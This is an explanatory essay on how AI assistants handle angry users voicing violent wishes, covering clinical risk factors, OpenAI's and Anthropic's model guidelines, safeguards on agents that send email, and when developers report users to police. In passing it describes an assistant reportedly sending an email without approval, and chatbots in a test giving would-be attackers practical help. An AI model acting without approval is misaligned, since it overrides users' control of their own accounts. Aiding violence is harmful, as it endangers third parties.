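A cap on influence could also protect preferences that ought to change. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing an assistant with no intervention isn't enough when someone's preferences already reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. A user who has learned to apologise to a partner who hits them may need to change a great deal, and soon. Franklin and colleagues cite the view that influence interferes with autonomy when people are unaware of it, but that learning and deliberately working on one's own character don't. By that standard, an assistant can openly tell this user about the law, even if doing so transforms what they want.

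No one has tested the proposal. Kanwal and Tran present it as a sketch and leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, which baseline to use and how much influence is too much. An assistant can't observe a person's preferences directly, so a developer would have to estimate them from what the person says and does, including the ratings they give.

None of these methods uses feedback from the colleague. If 70% of the users in the worked example still wanted the inflaming reply after a day's thought, training would multiply its odds by 5.4 as before, and the developer would need some other training signal, such as a written rule against false accusations, to penalise that reply.

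## How an assistant can tell venting from a settled aim

An angry user's message reaches an assistant as a few lines of text. The assistant can compare what the user says with what they ask for, and some assistants can also draw on earlier conversations. But it can't hear the user's voice, smell alcohol or call a relative. Psychiatrists and psychologists can do some of these things, and they still find it hard to tell which patients with violent fantasies will act on them.

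### What clinicians look for

In *Violent Fantasy, Dangerousness, and the Duty to Warn and Protect*, Gellerman and Suddath found no fantasy that reliably predicts violence. Much of their closing advice to clinicians is therefore about the patient. The advice is to consider whether the patient has been violent before and whether they have a serious mental disorder, a problem with drink or drugs, or trouble controlling their impulses. Clinicians are also advised to consider whether the patient has recently lost a relationship, and how they usually cope with that kind of stress.

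The clinician can then ask how much the fantasy preoccupies the patient, whether it involves a particular person, and what the patient has done about it. Steps towards an attack and the ability to carry one out matter even if the patient hasn't stated an intention. It may also help to know whether the patient has told anyone else, and whether that person was worried.

One court case they describe shows why behaviour matters so much. Over two years of therapy, Lee Morgenstein talked about fantasies of power, violence and revenge involving his neighbours' daughter, Kimberly McIntosh. Many jealous people have such fantasies, but Morgenstein had also fired pellets at her family's windows and bought and carried a knife. He later got a pistol and killed her.

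The same factors can mislead. Carl Carson fantasised about gun fights with the police, but he had no history of violence, and his hospital team decided he talked this way to shock people. Two days after leaving hospital he shot a security guard dead. Dwayne White, who had already killed a police officer, repeatedly told his psychologist about a fantasy of harming his wife with a gun. The psychologist thought White could distinguish fantasising from acting. Six months after first mentioning the fantasy, White attacked his wife with scissors. These cases reached court because somebody got hurt, so they can't show how often clinicians are right to judge a patient harmless.

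### Whether the fantasy is welcome

Clinicians call a thought ego-syntonic if it fits how a person sees themselves, and ego-dystonic if it feels alien or unwelcome. Gellerman and Suddath suggest asking which applies when someone has an uncommon fantasy, such as one of sexual torture. They don't suggest it for brief fantasies of killing someone in anger, which are common and usually come without real intention, even if the person has thought about how to do it. The question is still useful with ordinary anger, because it comes close to asking whether the person wants to have the desire.

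During a disability evaluation, a man named Pettus said he regretted not having hurt a coworker and that if he ever saw the man again he "would really try to kill him". Then he added, "I need to get over that." The first remark describes what he would want to do, and the second suggests that he would rather not want it. His evaluator noted that he had no history of violence and no plan to look for the coworker, and she considered his hostile feelings normal. She also called violent fantasies a "safety valve", but experiments on venting give little support to this pressure theory of anger.

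Whether a person welcomes a fantasy is a separate question from whether they want to act on it. On the bus home, someone can enjoy imagining a colleague's humiliation and still be determined never to bring it about, which is a second-order volition against acting on the fantasy. Someone else may find a fantasy unwelcome only because it keeps them awake.

People may act on a desire even if they wish they didn't have it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his craving and takes the drug anyway. If a user says "I hate that I keep thinking about this," they would probably welcome help in letting it go, but the remark is much weaker evidence that they will manage to.

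### What a chat can reveal

An assistant can notice some of what clinicians look for, but it has no way to check most of it.

| Factor | What a chat may reveal | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | An arrest or a fight that the user mentions | Police records, or the other person's version |
| Drink, drugs and self-control | "I'm on my second bottle" | How the user behaves when drunk |
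| Preoccupation | The same grievance week after week, if the assistant has a memory | Hours of brooding away from the screen |
| A particular target | A name, a job, a relationship | Whether the user could reach that person tonight |
| Related behaviour | A request for someone's address or daily routine | A drive past the house that the user never mentions |
| Attitude to the wish | "I need to get over this" | Whether the user means it |
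| Other people's reactions | "My brother says I'm scaring him" | What the brother saw |

Nearly every angry user has a target, so hearing a name does little to help the assistant tell venting from a settled aim.

A user's requests are better evidence of their aim than their threats are, because asking for something is behaviour, and the only kind an assistant observes directly. The user in the promotion case has talked about killing the colleague but has asked only for an email. If the user next asked when the colleague usually leaves the office, that request would fit the threat. The user might have an innocent reason, such as hoping to catch her for a talk, but the assistant would need to hear it before answering.

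These factors are meant for violence, so an assistant judging the email needs different ones. The user's aim is more likely to be settled if they wanted the same thing last week, have already collected the old drafts and dates, or have complained to someone and got nowhere. Their response to a draft may also help. A person who corrects the list of recipients probably intends to send it, while one who keeps asking for a worse word than "parasite" may just be enjoying themselves. This is guesswork, and the assistant can do better by asking whether the user wants to send the email or just vent, although some users won't know yet.

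### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against two opposite mistakes, which applies closely to the promotion case. One is to follow instructions only literally, or to seek only approval in the moment, which lets people down when they haven't thought of everything. The other is to decide privately what someone "really" wants, which replaces their judgement with the model's. OpenAI's example is that "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email." The model can raise that possibility and help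 the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide "as a decision the user has already made."

This approach sensibly respects the present request while considering what people endorse on reflection. The user gets a chance to reflect and may still reach the "wrong" answer. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and the angry email example has the same weakness. Almost everyone agrees that an assistant may warn users that they might regret sending the email. It is harder to say what the assistant should do when a user has heard the warning, considers the risk worth taking, and wants to send a message that is true but cruel.

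That passage doesn't mention the colleague, but other parts of the Spec cover her. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The Spec also sets limits that users can't lift. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the October revision, describes them as mostly prohibitions, such as those on contributing to direct physical harm or breaking the law. Libel could count as breaking the law, but a cruel, accurate email probably wouldn't violate either of these prohibitions.

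Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude takes a similar view of helpfulness. Anthropic wants Claude to consider what someone is asking for now, the deeper goal behind it, their right to make decisions within their own purview, and their long-term wellbeing. It doesn't want Claude to serve short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests. If a lawful activity would endanger only the person asking, Claude should generally lean towards that person's autonomy. If it could harm others, Claude should weigh factors such as how likely and severe the harm is, whether it can be undone, and whether the people affected have agreed to it. Clear ill intent can be a reason for Claude to refuse a request it would otherwise help with.

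Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The two approaches mostly lead to the same response to the company-wide email. Under either, the assistant can mention that the user may regret sending it, can help them say accurately and angrily what happened, and should refuse to invent an affair between the colleague and the director.

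Claude and ChatGPT might respond differently to a user who wants to send a truthful email and adds, "I want her never to work again." Claude is supposed to weigh the harm to the colleague case by case, so it might urge the user more strongly to complain to human resources, or decline to address the email to 400 people. OpenAI's passage on the angry email leans more towards warning the user and then helping. The difference is one of degree, since OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to refuse requests when the context reveals harmful intent.

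Both companies risk penalising candour. If an assistant refuses to write an email because the user admits to spite, the next user will hide their spite and get the email. Intent should therefore matter most where it changes what the assistant would be helping with, for example when a user asks for a colleague's home address and may want to hurt her rather than send her flowers. It should matter less when a user wants to send an accurate account of who wrote a report, because the account is accurate whatever the sender feels.

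OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind a new version or conflict with it, and a model may behave differently in situations its training didn't cover.

### Working through the email

Suppose the user writes, "She took my project and got my promotion. I could kill her. Write an email to the whole company that finishes her."

The assistant might begin, "That sounds infuriating, and I can help you do something about it." This brief reply acknowledges the anger, which may itself be calming, without judging a colleague who isn't there to answer. "I'm hearing a lot of anger right now" can sound detached, and "the work you allege is yours" sounds as if the assistant is taking the colleague's side. Cheng and colleagues found that some users take even a neutral reply as agreement. If the user answers, "So you agree she's a thief," the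 assistant should say that it has heard only one side and ask what happened.

In the same reply it can ask, "When you say you could kill her, is that how angry you are, or have you thought about hurting her?" Only the user knows, and a direct question lets an honest person clear it up in a few words. Such remarks rarely lead to violence, so the user will most likely say no, and the assistant should believe that and move on. If it asks again, or puts a crisis number under every message, the user will feel accused and may say less next time. The assistant shouldn't ask when someone says she could kill her husband for forgetting the milk. The question is reasonable here because the rest of the message is also about hurting the colleague.

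A denial is weak evidence, but some people will admit to more than the assistant expected. If the user says they have sat outside her house twice this week, the assistant can leave the email for later. It should ask whether they have been drinking, whether they have a weapon, and who could come and be with them, and it should urge them to call emergency services if they think they might act. It shouldn't help with anything that would bring them closer to her. The developer may also need to consider telling the police. People who have just been humiliated sometimes want to hurt themselves, so the assistant should also ask whether the user is safe.

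If the user answered "God, no," the assistant could then ask, "If this goes as well as it can, what's different a month from now?" This question follows Watson in asking about the user's values. The user might reply, "My name's on the project and my manager admits it," which they can achieve without finishing anybody. They might say, "Nothing, I just needed to tell someone," in which case they were venting and don't need an email. Or they might say, "She's gone," which would suggest that they do want her out.

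An assistant can spoil the question about next month by showing which answer it hopes for. It can also ask at the wrong moment, since a user who wanted an email and got a coaching session may reasonably feel patronised. OpenAI's account of the Spec gives a comparable example, in which someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company and a reply that first raises ethical questions counts as a violation. If the user ignores the question about next month, the assistant should go ahead and write the draft.

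The assistant can then offer a choice: "I can write a complaint to HR now, with dates and files, so they have to look into it. Or I can write the angry one and we can look at it again in the morning." The complaint gives the colleague a chance to answer, and it serves the user's stated aim better than an insult would. Keeping the angry draft overnight lets the user change their mind without having to admit tonight that they might. But if appeals against the promotion close at nine in the morning, the user could miss the deadline by waiting. Writing the angry version might also prolong the anger, so it is better to write only one draft of it.

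Perhaps the user says, "No. HR is her best friend. Everyone gets it, tonight." The assistant has explained the risk, and sending an accurate email is lawful and the user's choice. The assistant should write a good email without repeating the warning in new words or deliberately weakening the draft.

Then the user asks the assistant to add that the colleague slept with the director. "Do you know that, or are you guessing?" the assistant asks, and the user admits to guessing. "Then I'll leave it out, because it could wreck her life and you don't know that it's true. The rest is ready." The assistant refuses only one sentence and gives its real reason. Refusing the whole email would punish the user for the worst thing they asked for, and a lecture on gossip would add nothing. However, the user could have lied and said, "I saw them." An assistant can ask how the user knows something and word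 the draft to report only what the user witnessed, but a determined liar will still get some lies past it.

The assistant can fit the acknowledgement, the question about danger and the question about next month into one short reply. For many users, the second reply can contain the draft.

### When the assistant can press send

In an ordinary chat, the user has to copy the draft, open their email, add the recipients and press send. Each step is a small chance to reconsider. People who regret their online posts often say they were venting or highly emotional at the time, and these steps stop some people in that state from sending a message. An assistant connected to the user's email account can remove all of these steps.

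An assistant can also mistake venting for an instruction. "I should just send it to everyone" is an ordinary thing to say to a friend while angry. A chatbot that misreads it would only write an unwanted draft, but an assistant with access to the company address list would email 400 people.

*Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that Katie Jacobs Stanton, an investor who tried an assistant called Instinct, said it had sent an email on her behalf. The email was "innocuous", and The AI Downside collects stories against AI, so the incident is weak evidence of how common such errors are. It does show what kind of error to plan for, since other unapproved emails could do more harm.

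OpenAI says that a model acting in the world should minimise irreversible actions, keep what it does in proportion to the goal, avoid nasty surprises and favour steps that it can undo, while still working efficiently. In the case of the grievance, these considerations favour complaining to the manager before writing to the whole company, because the user can still send the wider message later but can't undo it once 400 people have read it.

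An assistant could schedule an angry email for the morning by default and make it easy to cancel. If the user wants to send it immediately, the assistant could ask for confirmation and show the number of recipients and the most damaging sentence. A specific warning such as "This tells 412 people that she stole your report" is harder to skim past than "Are you sure?", which people tend to click through without reading.

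The default should not apply when the user has a good reason to hurry, such as a deadline or the need to warn coworkers about a real danger. The default will also do little to stop patient people, since many people in the Dutch survey waited a week or more before taking revenge. Some users may prefer to set themselves a stricter rule, such as "Never send anything I write after midnight." That would be a policy in Bratman's sense, though enforcing it would restrain them much as the ropes restrained Ulysses.

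How well such delays hold up may depend on who can turn them off. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's October revision lets users explicitly override its principle on controlling side effects. That is reasonable for someone tired of approving calendar invitations, but a furious user can say "Stop asking and send it" just as explicitly. It would make sense to let users turn off routine confirmations but keep one for messages that accuse somebody in front of a large audience.

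### How assistants have done in tests

OpenAI has published the most relevant results, which concern danger that becomes clear only gradually. For example, a user might write on Monday that they want to hurt their ex, then ask in a new conversation on Thursday what time a certain gym closes. The second message looks harmless to a model that hasn't seen the first. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that raised a serious concern. A specially trained model writes these notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk.

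With these changes, safe responses in cases of possible harm to others improved by 52% across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. They improved by only 16% within a single long conversation. The gap may exist because a model without summaries had no information about the earlier conversations, so it had more room to improve.

The 52% improvement is in how often the model gave the reply OpenAI intended, such as calming the user, withholding dangerous details or suggesting a safer course, in test conversations built to resemble high-risk situations. OpenAI didn't measure violence, and it gave no starting or final rates. If the figure is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, which would leave most of the dangerous cases badly handled, or from 60% to about 91%. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that OpenAI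 retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, so the result may not hold for the models people use now, although OpenAI says it tested several models to check that the improvement would last.

The summaries should also be tested for the opposite error, treating an angry but harmless user as dangerous. OpenAI reports that people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for requests like recipes and homework, but it doesn't show how the assistant would treat someone who wrote "I could kill her" in March and in June wants help with a speech for the same colleague's leaving party. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. If a summary recorded a figure of speech as a plan, the assistant could be wary of that user for as long as the summary was kept. Summaries should record both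 what the user said and what they said they meant by it.

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ten popular chatbots. Its researchers posed as users interested in carrying out violent attacks and asked for practical information, and most of the chatbots gave some help. That is a serious failure, because the researchers meant the danger to be recognisable. But they wrote the conversations for the test, so the results don't measure how often real attackers get help. Companies have also replaced many of the models since then. A chatbot that refused to talk to anyone angry would have done very well on this test too.

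Neither test covers the user with the email. To find out whether an assistant can tell venting from a settled aim, researchers would have to record its guess during the conversation and ask the user a week later whether they had sent anything.

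## When an assistant's developer should alert the police

When a user's answers make the danger look real, the company behind the assistant has to decide whether to tell the police, although nobody there has met the user. If it says nothing about someone who means it, people may die. If it reports someone who was only venting, that person may lose a job or go to jail over words they thought were private. Therapists face a similar decision, and American courts have been ruling on it since the 1970s.

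### What courts have asked of therapists

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, when she returned from abroad. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They let him go because he seemed rational, and nobody warned Tarasoff. Two months later he killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a potential victim when they determine, or should determine, that a patient seriously endangers that person. Therapists may meet this duty, known as the duty to protect, by warning the victim, telling the police or doing whatever else the situation reasonably requires.

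The psychologist in this case did tell the police, so a company shouldn't assume that a report will keep anybody safe.

Therapists' duty to warn or protect varies by US state. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, cite a 2012 review that found that 33 states imposed the duty, 11 allowed therapists to break confidentiality but didn't require it, and six gave no guidance. Most states that impose the duty apply it only to imminent threats, but courts and commentators have taken "imminent" to mean anything from a few days to several months.

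The laws also differ on what triggers the duty. Felthous (2006) explains in *Warning a Potential Victim of a Person's Dangerousness* that the Tarasoff ruling is about danger, which a therapist has to assess, so it can cover a patient who never threatens anyone. California's later statute refers to a serious threat that the patient has communicated. Florida's law at the time let psychiatrists disclose what a patient had said if they judged that the patient seemed capable of the act and more likely than not to carry it out soon. A developer also has to choose what should trigger a report. Software can look for threats fairly easily, but a rule based only on threats would flag many people who are joking and miss dangerous people who are careful about what they type.

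Courts have also disagreed about how much a therapist should infer from a violent fantasy. *Violent Fantasy, Dangerousness, and the Duty to Warn and Protect* describes *McIntosh v. Milano*, a New Jersey case brought against Lee Morgenstein's psychiatrist after Morgenstein shot his neighbours' daughter. The psychiatrist asked the court to dismiss the claim, but it refused because it thought a jury should decide whether Morgenstein's revenge fantasies ought to have alerted him. Felthous suggests that the court failed to distinguish idle fantasies from serious intentions. The jury eventually sided with the psychiatrist.

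In *White v. United States*, a federal court accepted the psychologist's judgement of Dwayne White's fantasies and ruled that the hospital had no duty to warn his wife, whom he later attacked.

In the third case, a Georgia police officer told the psychologist assessing his fitness for duty about a vivid fantasy of killing his captain, several other people and himself. The psychologist took legal advice, waited two weeks and told the officer's superiors. The officer lost his rank and eventually his job. He sued for breach of confidentiality, and a jury awarded him damages. The officer's lawyers had argued that even the psychologist didn't think the danger was imminent.

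The professionals who kept quiet won their cases, and the one who disclosed a fantasy lost. But keeping quiet isn't always safe. Gellerman and Suddath also describe a psychoanalyst who told nobody that a trainee child psychiatrist had admitted to sexual feelings for children. The trainee later assaulted a patient, and a court found the analyst negligent.

### From an automated flag to a police report

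In the process OpenAI described in April 2026, staff who review an automated flag also look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on. A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to rate the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others, even when the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time.

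That flexibility makes sense because people planning an attack have good reason to leave out the details. But it also makes it hard for an angry user to know what would get them reported.

*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports further changes that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if that happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence.

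Ending a chat could stop an assistant from encouraging a user's fantasy for hours. But the assistant then can't ask whether the user is serious, and a reviewer who reads the transcript later will have less evidence.

In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or which countries they went to. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for user content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of the year, so OpenAI made more referrals in three months than it received requests of either kind in six.

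OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. As evidence, it linked to two news stories, one about a farmer in Brazil and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account for graphic descriptions of gun violence. Dupré writes in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, several reviewers urged the company's leaders to tell the local authorities. The leaders decided against it and closed the account. OpenAI later admitted that the user had opened another one. In February 2026 she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five pupils and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. More than two dozen others were wounded.

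Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police to the account. Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits against the company. OpenAI admits that it did not report the account, but the claim that this makes it legally responsible for the deaths is an allegation. No one can know whether a police visit in June would have prevented the attack eight months later.

Reviewers who were right to be alarmed might still have had no grounds for a report under a strict reading of "imminent". Johnson and colleagues describe advice to therapists to think less about imminence and more about whether the patient could carry out the threat, for example whether they have been violent before. The police can often look up a person's history of violence when a developer can't, which is a reason to involve them in some cases where the developer isn't sure.

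### People whom companies reported

The Florida case is the best evidence that a referral can help. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst began telling ChatGPT about a break-up. According to court documents Berrien quotes in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, he wrote, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month," and described waiting for his former girlfriend at her gym with a gun. OpenAI gave the FBI two months of his messages, and the FBI passed them to the local sheriff. A deputy who read them saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning rather than "vague emotional outbursts."

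The man had also been harassing the woman from a series of app-generated phone numbers. Lopez (2026), in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, reports that she hadn't gone to the police. She was afraid of him but still had feelings for him and hoped he would stop. Detectives matched his chat logs to anonymous messages on her phone, which gave them evidence of what he had done as well as what he had typed to ChatGPT. They might never have looked for that evidence without OpenAI's report.

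In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill, and illegal use of a phone. The judge gave him eight years' probation and withheld a formal conviction, under a deal that the woman approved. The plea doesn't establish that he would have killed her, and his lawyer said he owned no guns and was having a mental health crisis.

The Brazilian case is less clear. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly told ChatGPT, over two months, that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Rijo reports that the farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

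The Florida deputy also saw only the user's side of the conversation. The chatbot's replies could change the meaning of "I'd wait by her car" if it had just asked how a character in a story would do it, or had spent an hour encouraging the user. A developer might prefer not to hand over replies that make its product look bad, so police and defence lawyers should insist on seeing the whole exchange.

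Anthropic has reported at least one user too. In late September 2026 a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. According to Dellinger's *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (2026), she wrote the next night that she had bought a gun that day. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and staff read them and alerted the police, who arrested her. She is charged with making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. In Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026), the sheriff says she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

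These are allegations, and a court may have to decide who received this woman's words. The Supreme Court has said that whether words are a threat depends on what they convey to the person who receives them. The man in the other Florida case sent his threats to the woman he was threatening, but if this woman wrote only to Claude, the sheriff's office learned of the threat because Anthropic passed it on.

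Anthropic still had good reason to call the police. A named target, a stated intention and a new gun would alarm most people, and officers could find out whether the gun existed. Whether she should go to prison for what she typed is a separate question, and Anthropic doesn't decide it.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose users voice a wish to hurt someone in a million conversations, and an attack follows 100 of them. A company's detector catches 90% of the conversations that precede an attack and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These figures are invented, and the detector is almost certainly better than any real one.

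Suppose a detector screens a million conversations, 100 of which are dangerous. It flags 90 of the dangerous ones and 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 harmless ones. If the company reported every flagged conversation to the police, the police would investigate about 111 harmless users for each dangerous one.

Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. The table shows the results if they pass on 80% of the dangerous ones, for two different rates of mistakenly passing on harmless ones.

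| | Followed by an attack | Not followed by one | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Passed on by reviewers who wrongly pass 5% | 72 | 500 | 13% |
| Passed on by reviewers who wrongly pass 0.7% | 72 | 70 | 51% |

To meet a standard like "more likely than not", the reviewers must dismiss more than 99% of the harmless conversations that the software flagged. They also dismiss 18 dangerous ones, and the software missed another ten.

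At ten minutes each, one person could read all 10,089 flagged conversations in about 42 working weeks. But the reviewers can't achieve that accuracy just by reading the same sentence more carefully than the software did. They can quickly rule out song lyrics, fiction and exaggeration. The remaining users sincerely wish someone harm, but nearly all of them will do nothing, and even experienced clinicians struggle to identify the few who will act.

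Reviewers need evidence beyond the user's anger. They can check whether the user has asked for the target's address, whether they have described earlier violence or a recent purchase, and how they replied when the assistant asked if they meant it. A sign that appears far more often before attacks than in other angry conversations is stronger evidence of danger than yet another furious message.

The table also simplifies what counts as a mistake. The Florida man attacked nobody, so he would appear among the false alarms, yet the woman he was stalking needed help. And if a police visit deterred a user who was about to attack, the company would never learn that its alarm was correct.

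### How sure a company should be

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the harm from each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that the user will attack someone, and *e* the probability that a police report would prevent it. *L* is the harm an attack does, and *W* is the harm of reporting someone harmless. Reporting is worthwhile on average when:

p × e × L > (1 − p) × W

Suppose an attack is 100 times as bad as a needless report, and the police prevent one attack in four. The company should then report anyone with more than about a 4% chance of attacking. Users passed on by the less accurate reviewers have a 13% chance on average, which is above that threshold, while users flagged by the detector but not yet reviewed average 0.9%, which is below it. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless report, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and the company should send all 10,089 alarms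 to the police without reading them.

Many people would say that a death is more than a thousand times as bad as an awkward conversation with a police officer. This is the strongest argument for reporting freely, and Tumbler Ridge strengthens it. The potential victim also has a claim. Johnson and colleagues base the duty to protect on her right not to suffer a preventable death, which she can hold against a clinician who knows about the danger and can act. A developer whose staff have read the threat is in much the same position.

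But a needless report can do far more damage than an awkward conversation. Gellerman and Suddath describe a California teacher who sought psychological help and said he might go "postal". The hospital called the police, and he spent two months in jail on charges that a court eventually dismissed. The value of *e* also falls as the number of reports increases. Police officers saw Poddar in person and let him go, and officers with thousands of other reports to investigate would have even less time to judge each case correctly.

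The formula also leaves out people who stop talking. After the Tarasoff ruling, therapists worried that patients would keep violent thoughts to themselves and go without treatment. Angry users could do the same if they heard that an assistant's developer reports people for venting, and some of them would have calmed down after a conversation. Users who are seriously planning violence would also learn to keep quiet, which would make the detector worse. The size of this effect is uncertain and probably depends on how people expect a company to treat them. In research that Johnson and colleagues cite, therapists said that reporting a patient helped the relationship or made no difference when they had discussed the report with the patient beforehand, but damaged it when they hadn't.

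Johnson and colleagues recommend that therapists who are considering a warning first tell the patient so and explore whether the threat is sincere. A company's reviewer never speaks to the user, but the assistant can do part of this by asking directly about violent intent. It could also say that staff may read the conversation if someone's life seems to be at risk. Telling users this would be fairer to people who think of the assistant as a diary, but it might also prompt a determined attacker to delete the account or act sooner. For that reason, the assistant shouldn't announce a report that staff are about to make.

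A company differs from a therapist in other ways that affect the threshold. Therapists know their patients, can see them again in two days, and can sometimes have them committed to hospital. Johnson and colleagues mention evidence that many San Francisco therapists use commitment for patients who pose a threat. A company has fewer options between doing nothing and calling the police. It can close the account, but the Tumbler Ridge attacker got around this. In April OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact to notify when they may need support. If someone is drunk and furious but has no plans, a worried brother might help more than a police officer.

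On the other hand, a company has an exact record of what the user wrote, and its assistant may have helped with the plan. A therapist who had given a patient directions to the victim's gym could hardly cite confidentiality as a reason not to call the police.

This supports a low threshold for having a person read a conversation and a much higher one for calling the police. Staff shouldn't report the user in the promotion case, who wrote "I could kill her" and asked for an email. Staff should look closely if the same user says they have sat outside her house twice this week, and call the police at once if the user also has a weapon or states a plan to use one. They shouldn't wait for a date, since people who intend violence may not give one. The report should include both sides of the conversation, explain what remains uncertain, and ask the police to check on the person in danger as well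 as the user, because nobody did that for Tarasoff.

Outsiders can't yet judge where OpenAI's threshold lies in practice. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, but Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or many other basic figures. The most useful numbers would be how many flagged conversations staff read, how many they reported, and how often the police found a weapon, a frightened victim or nothing.
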